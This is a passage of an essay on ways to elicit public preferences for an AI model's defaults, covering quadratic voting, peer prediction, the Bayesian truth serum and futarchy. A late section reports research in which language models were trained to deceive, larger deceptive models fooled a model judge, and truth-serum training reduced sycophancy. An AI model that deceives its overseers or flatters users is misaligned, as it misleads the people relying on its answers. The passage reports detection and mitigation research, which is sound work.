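| v to the power 1.5 | 4.0 to 3.6, V wins | 4.0 to 1.9, V wins |
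| v squared | 1.5 to 2.0, B wins | 1.5 to 1.25, V wins |
| v cubed | 1.0 to 1.6, B wins | 1.0 to 1.2, B wins |

Only the squared price picks the option that is worth more in both contests, B in the first and V in the second. The flatter price favours the one person who cares most, and the steeper price favours the larger group.

A flat price is even worse. An extra vote is worth 3 dollars to V's supporter and at most 2 dollars to each of the others. If every vote costs 2.50 dollars, she keeps buying until she runs out of money or more votes would no longer help, while the others buy none. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) show that as the price approaches a flat one, the voter who cares most comes to decide the outcome alone, and as the price rises more steeply with each extra vote, the result approaches one person, one vote. They prove that when all voters agree on p, only squared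 prices always make the option with the higher total value win.

### What happens in a large electorate

Voters do not quite agree on p, even in theory. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse a vote between two options in which each person's value is drawn independently from the same bounded range. Each voter knows her own value and how common each value is, but not anyone else's value. People care only about their expected gain, and a very close result counts partly for each side. Under these assumptions, the expected loss compared with the best decision shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, in any equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes. In their later paper, they add that the loss is typically inversely proportional to the number of voters.

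To see how the equilibrium behind this result works, suppose people on average favour B, and the most extreme opponent would pay up to 100 dollars to have V instead. If B led by only 5 votes, she could overturn the result for a little over 25 dollars, and so could many milder opponents. B's supporters therefore have to build a lead of about 10 votes, which costs about 100 dollars to overturn, so only someone at the very end of the range would try. A larger electorate is less likely to contain such a person. These rare extremists are much more likely than other voters to decide the result, so p isn't the same for everyone.

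B's lead stays near 10 votes whether there are a thousand voters or a million. With a million, the average voter adds about a hundred-thousandth of a vote to the lead, which costs a ten-billionth of a dollar. Hardly anyone would vote this way. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) expect the number of votes in a real election to differ dramatically from what the theory predicts, and social and psychological forces to determine most of what people do.

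Quadratic voting may still work when voters overestimate their chance of deciding the result, because votes stay proportional to values if everyone overestimates by the same factor. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015), Weyl uses approximations to find that departures from the standard model usually do little harm in plausible cases, and that some kinds of voter behaviour even help. Lalley and Weyl cite laboratory experiments in which votes were roughly proportional to values, with some noise. The errors would matter more if one side made bigger ones, for example because a campaign had convinced its supporters that every vote was crucial.

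### A hundred credits

According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), quadratic voting was originally proposed for decisions between two options, with voters paying in real money. Many practical versions instead give everyone the same number of credits to divide among several questions.

Suppose Ana has 100 credits to vote on two questions: whether the assistant should state its own views, and whether it should remember past conversations. She cares about them in the ratio 4 to 3. To get the most from her credits, she should make her votes on each question proportional to how much she cares about it times the chance that a vote will change the result. If both results look equally close, she casts 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second, which uses 8² + 6² = 100 credits.

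If she thinks the first question is half as likely to be close, the ratio becomes 2 to 3, and she casts about 5.5 votes on the first question and 8.3 on the second. A company that took her votes as a measure of her values would wrongly conclude that she cares more about memory. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) calculates the best division for a voter who knows how everyone else has voted. In its model, the best division also depends on the other votes.

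Credits also show less than money about how much Ana cares. If she paid for votes with money she could spend on other things, her spending would show how much the decision matters compared with the rest of her life. Lalley and Weyl try to preserve this comparison by assuming that people can save their credits for many later decisions, and that society considers the distribution of credits fair. In a single ballot, leftover credits are worthless, so she may as well spend them all. She would cast the same 8 and 6 votes if she cared ten times as much about both questions, or a tenth as much.

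This can give the wrong result even when everyone votes sensibly. Suppose Ben opposes Ana on the first question. He cares about it half as much as she does, but he has no interest in the second question, so he puts all his credits on the first and casts 10 votes against her 8. Now suppose the company adds a third question, about abortion, which matters to Ana three times as much as the first. If all three results are equally close, her best choice is to cast 3.1 votes on the first question, 2.3 on the second and 9.2 on the third. Her votes on the first question have fallen from 8 to 3.1, though she cares about it as much as before.

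Credits have an advantage on moral questions. A person with 100 credits can cast at most 10 votes on a question, whereas under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, people can report any sum.

Ana has no incentive to divide her credits honestly if the ballot is only a survey and nobody will act on the result. The budget stops her from rating everything as extremely important, but it doesn't reward her for choosing the right things to cut. Experiments can still check whether forcing people to choose gives a better measure of what they care about.

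### Do the votes predict what people do?

The usual alternative to quadratic voting is a Likert item, which asks how strongly a person favours or opposes something. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) compared the two in a representative sample of 3,551 Americans. Each person gave opinions on ten policies, such as gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage, using one of three randomly assigned methods. The first group answered Likert items, the second group answered them and also said how important each issue was to them personally, and the third group had 100 credits to use on quadratic votes.

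The researchers then gave people chances to act on their opinions. Everyone entered a lottery with 40 prizes of $100 and could promise part of any prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them returned for further tests, including writing to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. For each method, the researchers measured how much behaviour changed from the lowest to the highest possible answer.

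Quadratic votes did significantly better than Likert items on the donation tests. In the later tests, the change in behaviour was at least twice as large for quadratic votes as for Likert items. Adding the importance question to Likert items increased the change by at most 50 percent, and the improvement was not statistically significant on any test. But the later samples were too small to establish that quadratic votes did better than Likert items with the importance question.

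The measure may also make quadratic voting look better than it is. The researchers rescaled all three sets of answers to run from 0 to 1. Few people reach the ends of the quadratic scale, because seven votes on one issue use up 49 credits. If answers bunch in the middle of a scale, the fitted line will be steeper, even if the answers predict donations no better. Cavaillé and colleagues say that noise increased along with the useful information, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. The donation task also limited people to one of the four groups, and such a forced choice is more like quadratic voting than like a Likert survey.

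Still, the budget separated people whom the simpler scale grouped together. Nearly everyone who answered on a Likert scale strongly favoured equal pay for women. Under quadratic voting, the more votes people cast for equal pay, the more likely they were to be women, as we would expect if the issue matters more to the people it affects.

An earlier experiment is less conclusive. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned members of an online panel to answer Likert items, cast quadratic votes, or do one and then the other. Just over 1,000 people completed each version. The survey tool came from Collective Decision Engines, a startup that Posner and Weyl (*Voting Squared*, 2015) co-founded to commercialize quadratic voting.

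People using quadratic voting took 132 seconds on average and revised their answers five times, while people using Likert items took 102 seconds and revised once. Quarfoot and colleagues see this as a sign of thought. Some of the extra time and revision surely comes from managing credits, because someone who runs out has to take votes away from an earlier answer. At the end, participants could ask for information on how to take action on each issue. Among strong supporters of a proposal, 42.3 percent asked under the Likert scale and 42.8 percent under quadratic voting, where three or more votes counted as strong support. Quadratic voting had the advantage of dividing this group further, with people who had cast four, five or more votes increasingly likely to ask.

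*I Can Show What I Really Like* (2021), by Cheng, Li and colleagues, used donation experiments to test whether the quadratic price itself makes a difference. Participants rated options such as causes that deserve public money, then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would donate to each. According to the Crowd Dynamics Lab's summary, quadratic votes matched the donations better than Likert answers did, and medium or large voting budgets worked better than small ones.

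A third experiment tested two other versions, one with a budget and a flat price per vote, and one with squared prices and no budget. Neither did significantly better than Likert items. The lab concludes that the budget and the squared price are both necessary, but it calls these results preliminary, and not finding a difference from Likert items doesn't show that either version does worse than quadratic voting. Comparing flat and squared prices with the same budget would settle this.

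An extra question about importance may be good enough for a survey that decides nothing, and it is easier for people than quadratic voting. It is less suitable when the ratings will affect a decision. If a developer asks people to rate importance without a budget, as OpenAI has done, anyone who wants more influence can choose the highest rating every time.

### Ballots and councils

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tried a simplified version on real political questions. They recruited 647 Californians to vote on four propositions being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, including ones on bilingual education and on requiring police to report undocumented immigrants. About half used the simplified quadratic voting, in which each person could cast four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5, or a single vote worth 2, with no more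 than one vote per proposition. The other half had one bonus vote to add to their ordinary ones. To give the votes some consequence, the researchers promised 250 dollars to an organization supporting each proposal that passed.

Every proposition had the same result as under majority voting. The researchers then simulated 10,000 elections by repeatedly redrawing voters from the sample. Under quadratic voting, a minority won at least one proposition in about 30 percent of the simulations. On average, quadratic voting achieved 98 percent of the possible improvement over coin flips, compared with 94 percent for majority voting, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the simulated voters used the votes that people had actually cast, 36 percent of the elections with a minority victory produced less total benefit than majority voting would have.

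People also concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent chose the single heavy vote, though under the theory only 24 percent should have, given their stated priorities.

To calculate the benefits, Casella and Sanchez needed to know how much people cared, so they asked everyone to divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. They couldn't find a practical way to reward honesty. The simplest idea was to pay each person a bonus for every proposition her side won, in proportion to the points she had given it. But she would then earn most by putting all her points on the proposition her side was most likely to win. So they had to judge quadratic voting against answers that people weren't rewarded for giving honestly.

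*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* reports a pilot in Brisbane that tested whether quadratic votes help elected officials. Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave residents either a Likert survey or a quadratic one and sent city councillors summaries of one or the other. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely in both cases. The slope was 0.71 for Likert and 0.74 for quadratic voting, where 1 would mean that support among councillors rose one for one with support among residents. With only about 25 councillors, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Councillors may also have distrusted the surveys or followed their party leaders regardless of what residents wanted.

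### Voting on an AI model

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, used quadratic voting to ask how an AI model should describe political videos. They showed 114 American users a model's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. After the users discussed it with an AI and with one another, they voted on four options: keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

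The researchers randomly varied whether votes were quadratic or one per token, and whether everyone had the same number of tokens or a fifth of participants held 80 percent of the tokens. The table shows the average share of tokens that people put on each option.

| Voting method and distribution of tokens | Keep current model | More facts | User feedback | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
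| Quadratic, unequal | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| One vote per token, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| One vote per token, unequal | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

According to the abstract, voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but all four groups ranked the options in the same order. The methods had clearer effects on what people thought of the process. Participants with quadratic votes and equal tokens were the least worried about unexpected results, and equal tokens made the vote seem more politically equal. Some participants doubted that any developer would follow the result. The study didn't test whether people's votes matched how much they cared, and with 27 to 30 people in each group, it could have missed moderate differences between the methods.

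Quadratic voting reduces the power of the favoured fifth in the unequal split. Each member of this group has 16 times as many tokens as anyone outside it. With one vote per token, the group controls 80 percent of the votes. With quadratic voting, it controls half, because each member has only 4 times as many votes as an ordinary participant who divides her tokens in the same way.

### Collusion and false accounts

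The rising price that restrains one intense voter also rewards people for spreading their votes. *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* describes two friends with 100 dollars each, one who cares only about cause A and one who cares only about cause B. If each spends everything on her own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If both spend 50 dollars on A and 50 on B, each buys about 7.07 votes for each cause, so each cause gets about 14.14 votes for the same money. The same strategy works with credits, and ten friends with ten separate causes could more than triple the votes for each cause.

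When votes cost money, people who want the same thing can gain even more by colluding. Someone who buys votes on her own ignores what they are worth to her allies. If ten like-minded people agree to count one another's benefit as their own, each should buy ten times as many votes. Under ordinary voting, the same ten people would cast ten votes with or without an agreement. Robin Hanson therefore argues in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that collusion is a bigger problem under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting.

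Such agreements may not hold. Each of the ten would have to spend a hundred times as much as before, and would do better by secretly buying fewer votes and letting the others pay. A secret ballot makes such cheating easy. It also makes it hard to buy votes from strangers, because a seller can't prove how she voted, but friends who trust each other don't need proof. One reply to *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* argues that an open alliance, such as the one between the Teamsters union and the civil rights movement, isn't collusion at all. But even an honourable alliance distorts quadratic voting as a measure of how much people care.

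*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) suggests adapting a remedy from quadratic funding, a related method of topping up donations to public projects. The remedy gives less weight to support from people who are closely connected to one another. To use it in a vote, the company would have to know who is connected to whom, and people who planned to trade votes would have a reason to hide their connections.

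One person with several accounts can do what the friends do without having to trust anybody. If votes cost money, 100 dollars buys 10 votes through one account and 20 when split evenly across four. If every account comes with 100 free credits, four accounts give her 40 votes instead of 10. Four accounts would also quadruple her votes in an ordinary online vote, so quadratic voting with free credits is no more vulnerable to multiple accounts, but it needs the same identity checks.

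### Wealth, and who writes the ballot

Quadratic voting with real money favours the rich, as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments do. Suppose one rich user would pay 50 dollars for V, and nine poor users would each pay 4 dollars for B. If they all have the same p, V wins by 50 to 36. But if a dollar means ten times as much to the poor users, the harm to them is about seven times the rich user's gain, and a simple majority vote would have chosen B, the better option. Lalley and Weyl prefer credits partly because wealth is unequal, and say that quadratic voting is not yet advisable in politics without more smaller-scale experiments.

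With credits, each vote depends on the whole list of questions, so whoever writes the list can affect the votes. A company that expected opposition to its default could add questions about abortion and gun control to the same ballot. Opponents who cared deeply about those subjects would have fewer credits left for the default, as Ana did when her 8 votes fell to 3.1. The company might do this without meaning to, by putting all its controversial questions in one survey.

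The length of the list also affects how hard it is to answer well. In Cavaillé and colleagues' study, 6 percent of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1 percent for the other methods, even though it began with a 90-second explanatory video. Quarfoot and colleagues found no difference in completion rates, but their participants rated quadratic voting slightly lower than Likert items, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5, and some complained that the budget kept them from saying how they felt. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on an issue, perhaps because they wanted to use up their last credits. A person with one credit left can buy only one vote, so the survey may record an opinion she doesn't have.

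Quarfoot and colleagues suggest letting people save unused credits or buy fractions of a vote. Saving would also make credits more like money, because voting on today's default would leave Ana with less influence over a later decision. For this to work, she would have to believe that the company will hold more ballots on questions she cares about and act on the results.

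## Can other people's answers take the place of an outcome?

Peer prediction uses a scoring rule with another person's answer in place of the missing outcome. It relies on people treating their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose the company asks users whether they would accept the stated view (V) as the common default. Ana would, and she may expect many others to as well, since she has no reason to think she is unusual. Ben wouldn't, and he may expect fewer people to accept it than Ana does. If their expectations differ in this way, the company can use a proper scoring rule to reward each of them for forecasting other users' answers, then infer each person's own view from the forecast.

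### Scoring one report against another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the method for reviews of things such as restaurants, films and research proposals. In their numerical example, a product is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and everyone knows that 85 percent of buyers like a good product and 45 percent like a mediocre one. A buyer who dislikes the product should conclude that it is probably mediocre and put the chance that the next buyer will like it at 54 percent, compared with 71 percent for a buyer who likes it.

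The obvious scheme, paying buyers for agreeing with each other, would encourage some of them to lie. Even a buyer who dislikes the product thinks the next buyer will probably like it, so she would do best to say that she liked it too.

Peer prediction pays a buyer according to how well her report predicts another buyer's. She says only whether she liked the product. The company turns her answer into a forecast of the chance that another buyer will report liking it, which is 71 percent if she liked it and 54 percent if she didn't. When the other buyer reports, the company gives that forecast a logarithmic score.

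| Her report | Implied chance that the other buyer liked it | Score if the other buyer reports liking it | Score if the other buyer reports disliking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Disliked it | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

A buyer who disliked the product expects a score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for lying. A buyer who liked it expects −0.60 for saying so and −0.66 for lying. The company can add a constant so that nobody loses money, and multiply the scores until trying the product carefully is worth the effort. With three or more buyers, it can also charge each of them another buyer's score, so that the payments add up to zero.

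Honesty is best here only if the other buyer is honest. Honesty by both buyers is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by being the only one to lie. Being a Nash equilibrium is a weaker property than strategyproofness.

The company also has to know the figures of 50, 85 and 45 percent. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, which a film site has in large numbers. No such record exists for a question about AI defaults that people have never answered. If raters' tastes differ, the company has to model those too, for instance by using past ratings to learn who likes action films. This is sensible for films, but on questions of value, the differences in taste are what the company was trying to find out.

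### The same correlation in an auction

Economists had already used this kind of correlation to design auctions. In 1985 and 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller who knows how bidders' valuations are correlated can often take the whole gain from a sale.

Suppose a painting is worth either 100 or 400 dollars to each of two bidders, and each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other values it the same as she does. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, which makes honest bidding best. A bidder who values the painting at 400 dollars makes 300 dollars if her rival values it at 100, so she gains 100 dollars on average. The seller then adds a side bet in which each bidder pays 200 dollars if her rival bids 400 and receives 100 dollars if her rival bids 100. A high-value bidder expects to lose 100 dollars on this bet (2/3 × 200 − 1/3 × 100), which wipes out her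 gain, while a low-value bidder expects to break even. Neither can change the side bet with her own bid, so both still bid honestly.

The scheme has the same weaknesses as Neeman's bets about the streetlamp. But the bidders in this example would have been honest without the side bet, because the winner gets the painting. In peer prediction, the bet on other people's reports has to be the whole reason people are honest.

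### Asking for an answer and a prediction

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which works even if the company doesn't know what respondents expect of each other. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her score is

ln(x_k / y_k) + α × [sum over all answers j of x_j × ln(p_j / x_j)].

Here k is the answer she gave, x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for that share, and p_j is her own prediction. The part in brackets is a logarithmic scoring rule for her prediction, and α is its weight. It is zero if she predicts every share exactly and negative otherwise.

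The first term, the information score, depends on her own answer. If 40 percent of people give an answer and the average prediction was 30 percent, everyone who gave it scores ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the other 60 percent all gave the same answer, and the average prediction for it was 70 percent, they each score ln(6/7), or about −0.15. An answer gets a positive score when it is more common than people predicted, so even an answer that 90 percent of people give gets a negative score if the average prediction was 95 percent.

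The question about accepting V, with the numbers from the product example, shows why this rewards honesty. Users think the share who would accept V is equally likely to be 85 or 45 percent. Ana would accept it, so she predicts 71 percent will say "yes". Ben wouldn't, so he predicts 54 percent. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, the information scores are as follows.

| True share who would accept V | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
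|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| 45% | −0.30 | 0.38 |

If the true share is 85 percent, the average prediction is only about 68 percent, because people like Ben pull it down, so "yes" is surprisingly common. Ben gives this case a 21 percent chance. He expects 0.15 from answering "no" and −0.19 from answering "yes". Ana gives it a 65 percent chance, and expects 0.04 from "yes" and −0.34 from "no". Both expect to do better by answering honestly, even though Ben expects to be in the minority. The company can use this method without knowing the 85 or 45 percent figures.

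The surveyor does have to ask for the predictions as well as the answers. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) proves that asking for answers alone can't make honesty an equilibrium when the surveyor doesn't know what respondents believed beforehand.

### What respondents have to believe

The truth serum assumes that respondents have a common prior, meaning that their predictions differ only because their opinions do. This is a strong assumption for political questions, where people also differ in their friends and news sources.

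Suppose Ben has seen a confidential poll in which 85 percent of users would accept V. He still wouldn't accept it himself, but he now expects a truth serum score of 0.22 if he says "yes" and −0.73 if he says "no", so he has an incentive to lie. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem with yes-men, who know something about what the boss thinks and report that instead of their own view. They suggest asking for the extra information separately, before the respondent reports her own view. For this to work with Ben, he would have to be willing to share his poll.

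A different problem arises when everyone has read a poll saying that 60 percent of users would accept V. Ana and Ben will then both predict about 60 percent, whatever they think themselves. If 60 percent do say "yes", both answers score ln(1), which is zero, and neither Ana nor Ben has a reason to be honest. So the reward for honesty is weakest on heavily polled questions, such as abortion and gun control, and strongest where people have little besides their own opinions to base a prediction on.

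This requirement is easy to overlook. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that tried to design a payment scheme for honest grading at universities. The scheme compared an instructor's grades with a statistic constructed to be independent of anything that instructor had observed. It therefore couldn't reward honesty, and it was rejected at the project's review stage.

Strength of preference is harder to elicit than a "yes" or "no". To learn that Ana's number for V is 0.6, the company would need people whose number is 0.6 to make different predictions about the public from people whose number is 0.5. It seems doubtful that such a small difference would change anyone's predictions.

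The group also has to be large, because each person's own answer affects the shares. Suppose ten people respond, everyone predicts that 30 percent will say "no", and three of the nine besides Ana do. If Ana truthfully says "yes", the prediction is exactly right and her information score is 0. If she lies and says "no", her answer raises the share to 40 percent and her score to 0.29. Among a thousand people, the same lie would raise her score to only about 0.003. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version in 2012 that works with as few as three respondents, but only for questions with two possible answers.

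### When everyone gives the same answer

Since honesty is best only if other people are honest, respondents can also settle on dishonest answers. In the product example, suppose every buyer says she liked the product, whatever she thought of it. Each buyer then scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. A buyer who says "disliked" instead scores −0.62, so nobody gains by switching. The buyers therefore have an equilibrium that gives them higher scores than honesty but gives the company no information about what they thought.

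Under the truth serum, everyone giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, but it no longer scores higher than honesty. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero. With α set to 1, the scores always add up to zero, so honest people average zero as well. Everyone stating the opposite of what they think is also an equilibrium, and it scores as well as honesty because the formula doesn't depend on what the answers mean. Cvitanić and colleagues show that every strict equilibrium of the truth serum (one in which anyone who deviates alone expects a lower score) is either honest or a consistent relabelling of the honest answers.

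Moral questions often have an answer that sounds respectable, and a million strangers could easily converge on it, even though they are unlikely to agree to say the opposite of what they think. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) is part of a line of research on making honesty the best-paying equilibrium, so that people who look for the most profitable way to answer will answer honestly.

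### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

Surrogate scoring rules aim to keep each respondent honest whether or not the others are. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) treat another person's report as an error-prone reading of the true outcome and adjust the payment to correct for the errors.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.7. The payer can't see the weather, but has a witness who is right 80 percent of the time, whether it rains or not. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster should get 0.91 for rain and 0.51 for dry weather. Paying those amounts based on the witness's report would narrow the gap between the average payments, because the witness is sometimes wrong. To correct for this, the payer gives the forecaster (0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.51)/0.6, or 1.04, when the witness reports rain, and (0.8 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 0.91)/0.6, or 0.38, when the witness reports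 dry weather. On average, the forecaster then gets the same payment as if the payer had seen the weather. If it rained, the average is 0.8 × 1.04 + 0.2 × 0.38, or 0.91, and if it stayed dry, the average is 0.51.

The payer still has to find out how reliable the witnesses are. Liu and colleagues estimate this from their reports on many similar questions, such as whether each of a journal's studies will replicate. The payer must also know, from some other source, whether the correct answer is "yes" more than half the time, because otherwise an honest group would look just like a group that reversed every report. With enough questions and people, each person does best by reporting honestly whatever the others do, provided that each person treats all the questions alike. On 14 sets of real forecasts, the method measured forecasters' accuracy better than earlier peer-prediction methods did.

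However, surrogate scoring rules need a true outcome to exist, even if nobody ever sees it. When two forecasters disagree about whether a study will replicate, they are guessing about the same fact. There is no such fact behind Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 0.2, so a payer who treated Ben's answer as a faulty reading of Ana's would be correcting a difference that isn't an error. The method could help score forecasts that bear on a value question, but not the values themselves.

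### Paying more than the decision is worth

So far Ana has cared only about her score. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that this literature generally assumes people get nothing from the way the payer uses their reports. The assumption is reasonable for someone reviewing a toaster she already owns, but not for Ana. She would accept V as the default, but she prefers the balanced summary (B) and can make it more likely to be chosen by claiming that V is unacceptable.

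Suppose the company pays 10 dollars a point and getting B instead of V is worth 400 dollars to Ana. By the table of information scores, she expects 0.04 points from an honest "yes" and −0.34 from a false "no", so lying costs her 3.80 dollars on average. On a panel of 100, if she has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the result, the lie is worth 8 dollars to her on average, so she comes out ahead by lying. On a panel of 10,000, if her chance is 1 in 5,000, the lie is worth only 8 cents and she does better by being honest.

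Miller and colleagues point out that a payer can overcome a conflict of interest of any given size by multiplying the scores. For Ana on the panel, paying more than 21 dollars a point would be enough. Ben could lose almost a whole point if 85 percent of people turned out to accept V. To make sure nobody lost money, the company would also have to pay everyone about 20 dollars for taking part. That comes to about 2,000 dollars for the panel, which an AI company can afford.

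But the company can't see that the default is worth 400 dollars to Ana. If it were worth 10,000, the lie would be worth 200 dollars, and she would lie unless the company paid more than 500 dollars a point. Someone who thinks that nudging voters is wrong at any price might lie no matter how much the company paid. The company could ask people how much they care, but they would have the same reason to lie about that. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) observes, all these mechanisms rely on payments, so an election or public consultation couldn't use them without paying people for their answers.

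In a large survey, small payments may be enough to keep people honest when they act separately. An organized campaign is harder to deal with, because the truth serum can reward its members for lying. Suppose 30 percent of users honestly find V unacceptable, and everyone predicts 30 percent. A campaign then persuades another 10 percent, who would accept V, to call it unacceptable. The share rises to 40 percent, so each campaigner earns 0.29 points for lying, while everyone who honestly calls V acceptable loses 0.15. If other respondents saw the campaign coming and predicted 40 percent, the campaigners would get no bonus, but they would also lose nothing and would still have moved the decision.

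### AI models as respondents

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on AI models, mainly to get true answers when nobody can check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) uses it to compare and train language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model is to give a particular answer. It then reads the evaluated model's answer and estimates again. If the probability rises from 20 to 40 percent, the evaluated model earns ln(40/20), or 0.69. An informative answer should help the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

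The researchers used 37,079 questions with checkable answers in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They hid the correct answers from the scoring method and used them only to test it. In the training experiment, they taught a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

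Peer prediction caught deception better when the expert was much smaller than the models it was scoring. A judge's verdicts were worse than random guesses when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it gains more from an honest answer and loses more from a false one. The method also seems to work less well with a larger expert. In a test on single answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion.

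Two other results matter more for using the method on values. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better against deception in science and mathematics because models' prior beliefs differ less there. Prior beliefs probably differ more on value questions than in any of these subjects. Also, when two or three of four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive answers higher scores than the honest ones, while a much smaller expert still mostly gave the honest answers higher scores.

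In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (August 2026) used the truth serum itself as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths, each with a user's stated opinion. For each training question, a 3-billion-parameter model produced 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The researchers scored these responses against one another as if they came from 64 respondents.

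On 100 test questions, training with the truth serum cut the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion appeared from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy with that opinion present rose from 80 to 93 percent. Training the same model on the correct answers did about as well, with 5 percent of answers changing. A simpler method that also used correct answers reduced the share to 1 percent with about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where nobody has the correct answers.

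It is unclear why the reward worked. When Mytsyk and colleagues used only the information score, the model gave the same answer to almost everything. When they used only the prediction score, sycophancy fell nearly as much as with the full reward, even though that score doesn't depend on the model's own answer. They say their theory can't explain this. The small-group version by Witkowski and Parkes, which has the stronger guarantee for a group of 64, didn't significantly reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried four other models, and on three of them the effect on the true-or-false questions was small in either direction.

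These questions were factual too. The researchers also tested the model in five-turn conversations, including debates in which it had to defend an assigned position, and it resisted pressure for longer after training. But the debates had no correct answer, so the researchers checked only whether the model stuck to its opening one. Even if a model gave 64 honest answers to a value question, they would reflect its own leanings, and the company would still have to ask Ana and Ben for theirs.

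## Can a value question be turned into a forecast?

A forecast needs an outcome, so the company could look for a question that has one and use the answer to settle its value question. The best-known proposal of this kind keeps values and forecasts apart. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) describes a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives define national welfare as a number, which agencies measure afterwards. Speculators bet on which policies will raise that number, and a proposed policy becomes law when the bets clearly favour it.

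### Betting on a default

Suppose the company's users vote to measure how well a default works with a number W between 0 and 1, which combines users' satisfaction after a year and how accurately they can describe opposing political views. The company then opens two markets. In the first, people trade a contract that pays W dollars if the company adopts the balanced summary (B). If it doesn't adopt B, the company cancels every trade and returns the money. The second market works the same way for the stated view (V).

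Suppose the B contract trades at 62 cents and the V contract at 55. A trader who expects W to reach 0.70 under B can buy the B contract and expect to gain 8 cents if the company adopts B. If it doesn't, her trade is cancelled and she loses nothing. Her purchase also pushes the price up. Because each trader needs to consider only the cases in which her trade stands, each contract's price estimates W under that default. The company adopts B because its price is higher.

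Hanson leaves the choice of the welfare measure W to voting because he thinks governments fail mainly at pooling what people know. In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), he said he wanted to reform that part and "leave the value part alone". Under his proposal, representatives would start with something like GDP and gradually add leisure, lifespan or the environment. They would also have to decide how much foreigners and animals count, and no later event could settle a bet on the right weight for animals.

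### Do values and beliefs come apart?

In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that values and beliefs can't "be so easily separated". Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had never said separating them was easy. Econlib (2007) offers an example that supports Cowen's objection: studying health economics can undermine a student's conviction that nobody should put a price on human life.

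Ana runs into the same trouble when she votes on W. One proposed item would lower the score whenever users' opinions move towards the company's. How much weight she wants to give it depends on why she thinks opinions move. She hardly minds if the assistant's arguments persuade people, but she minds a lot if people simply trust the machine. Why opinions move is a question of fact, but she has to choose the weight before the betting starts. The company could split the item in two if it could measure the two causes separately.

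Or suppose Ana learns that V changes almost nobody's mind but still objects to it because she thinks a company shouldn't offer political opinions. Hanson allows a welfare measure to count some actions as bad in themselves. But if most users agree with Ana, W will contain a large penalty for V, and the traders can only confirm the vote. Hanson would have courts strike down welfare measures that encode a particular policy. He concedes that at worst his system would revert to something like ordinary democracy.

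Voting on the measure also brings back strategic voting. A supporter of V who expects it to leave users ignorant of opposing views has a reason to vote against including knowledge of those views in the measure, even if she values that knowledge.

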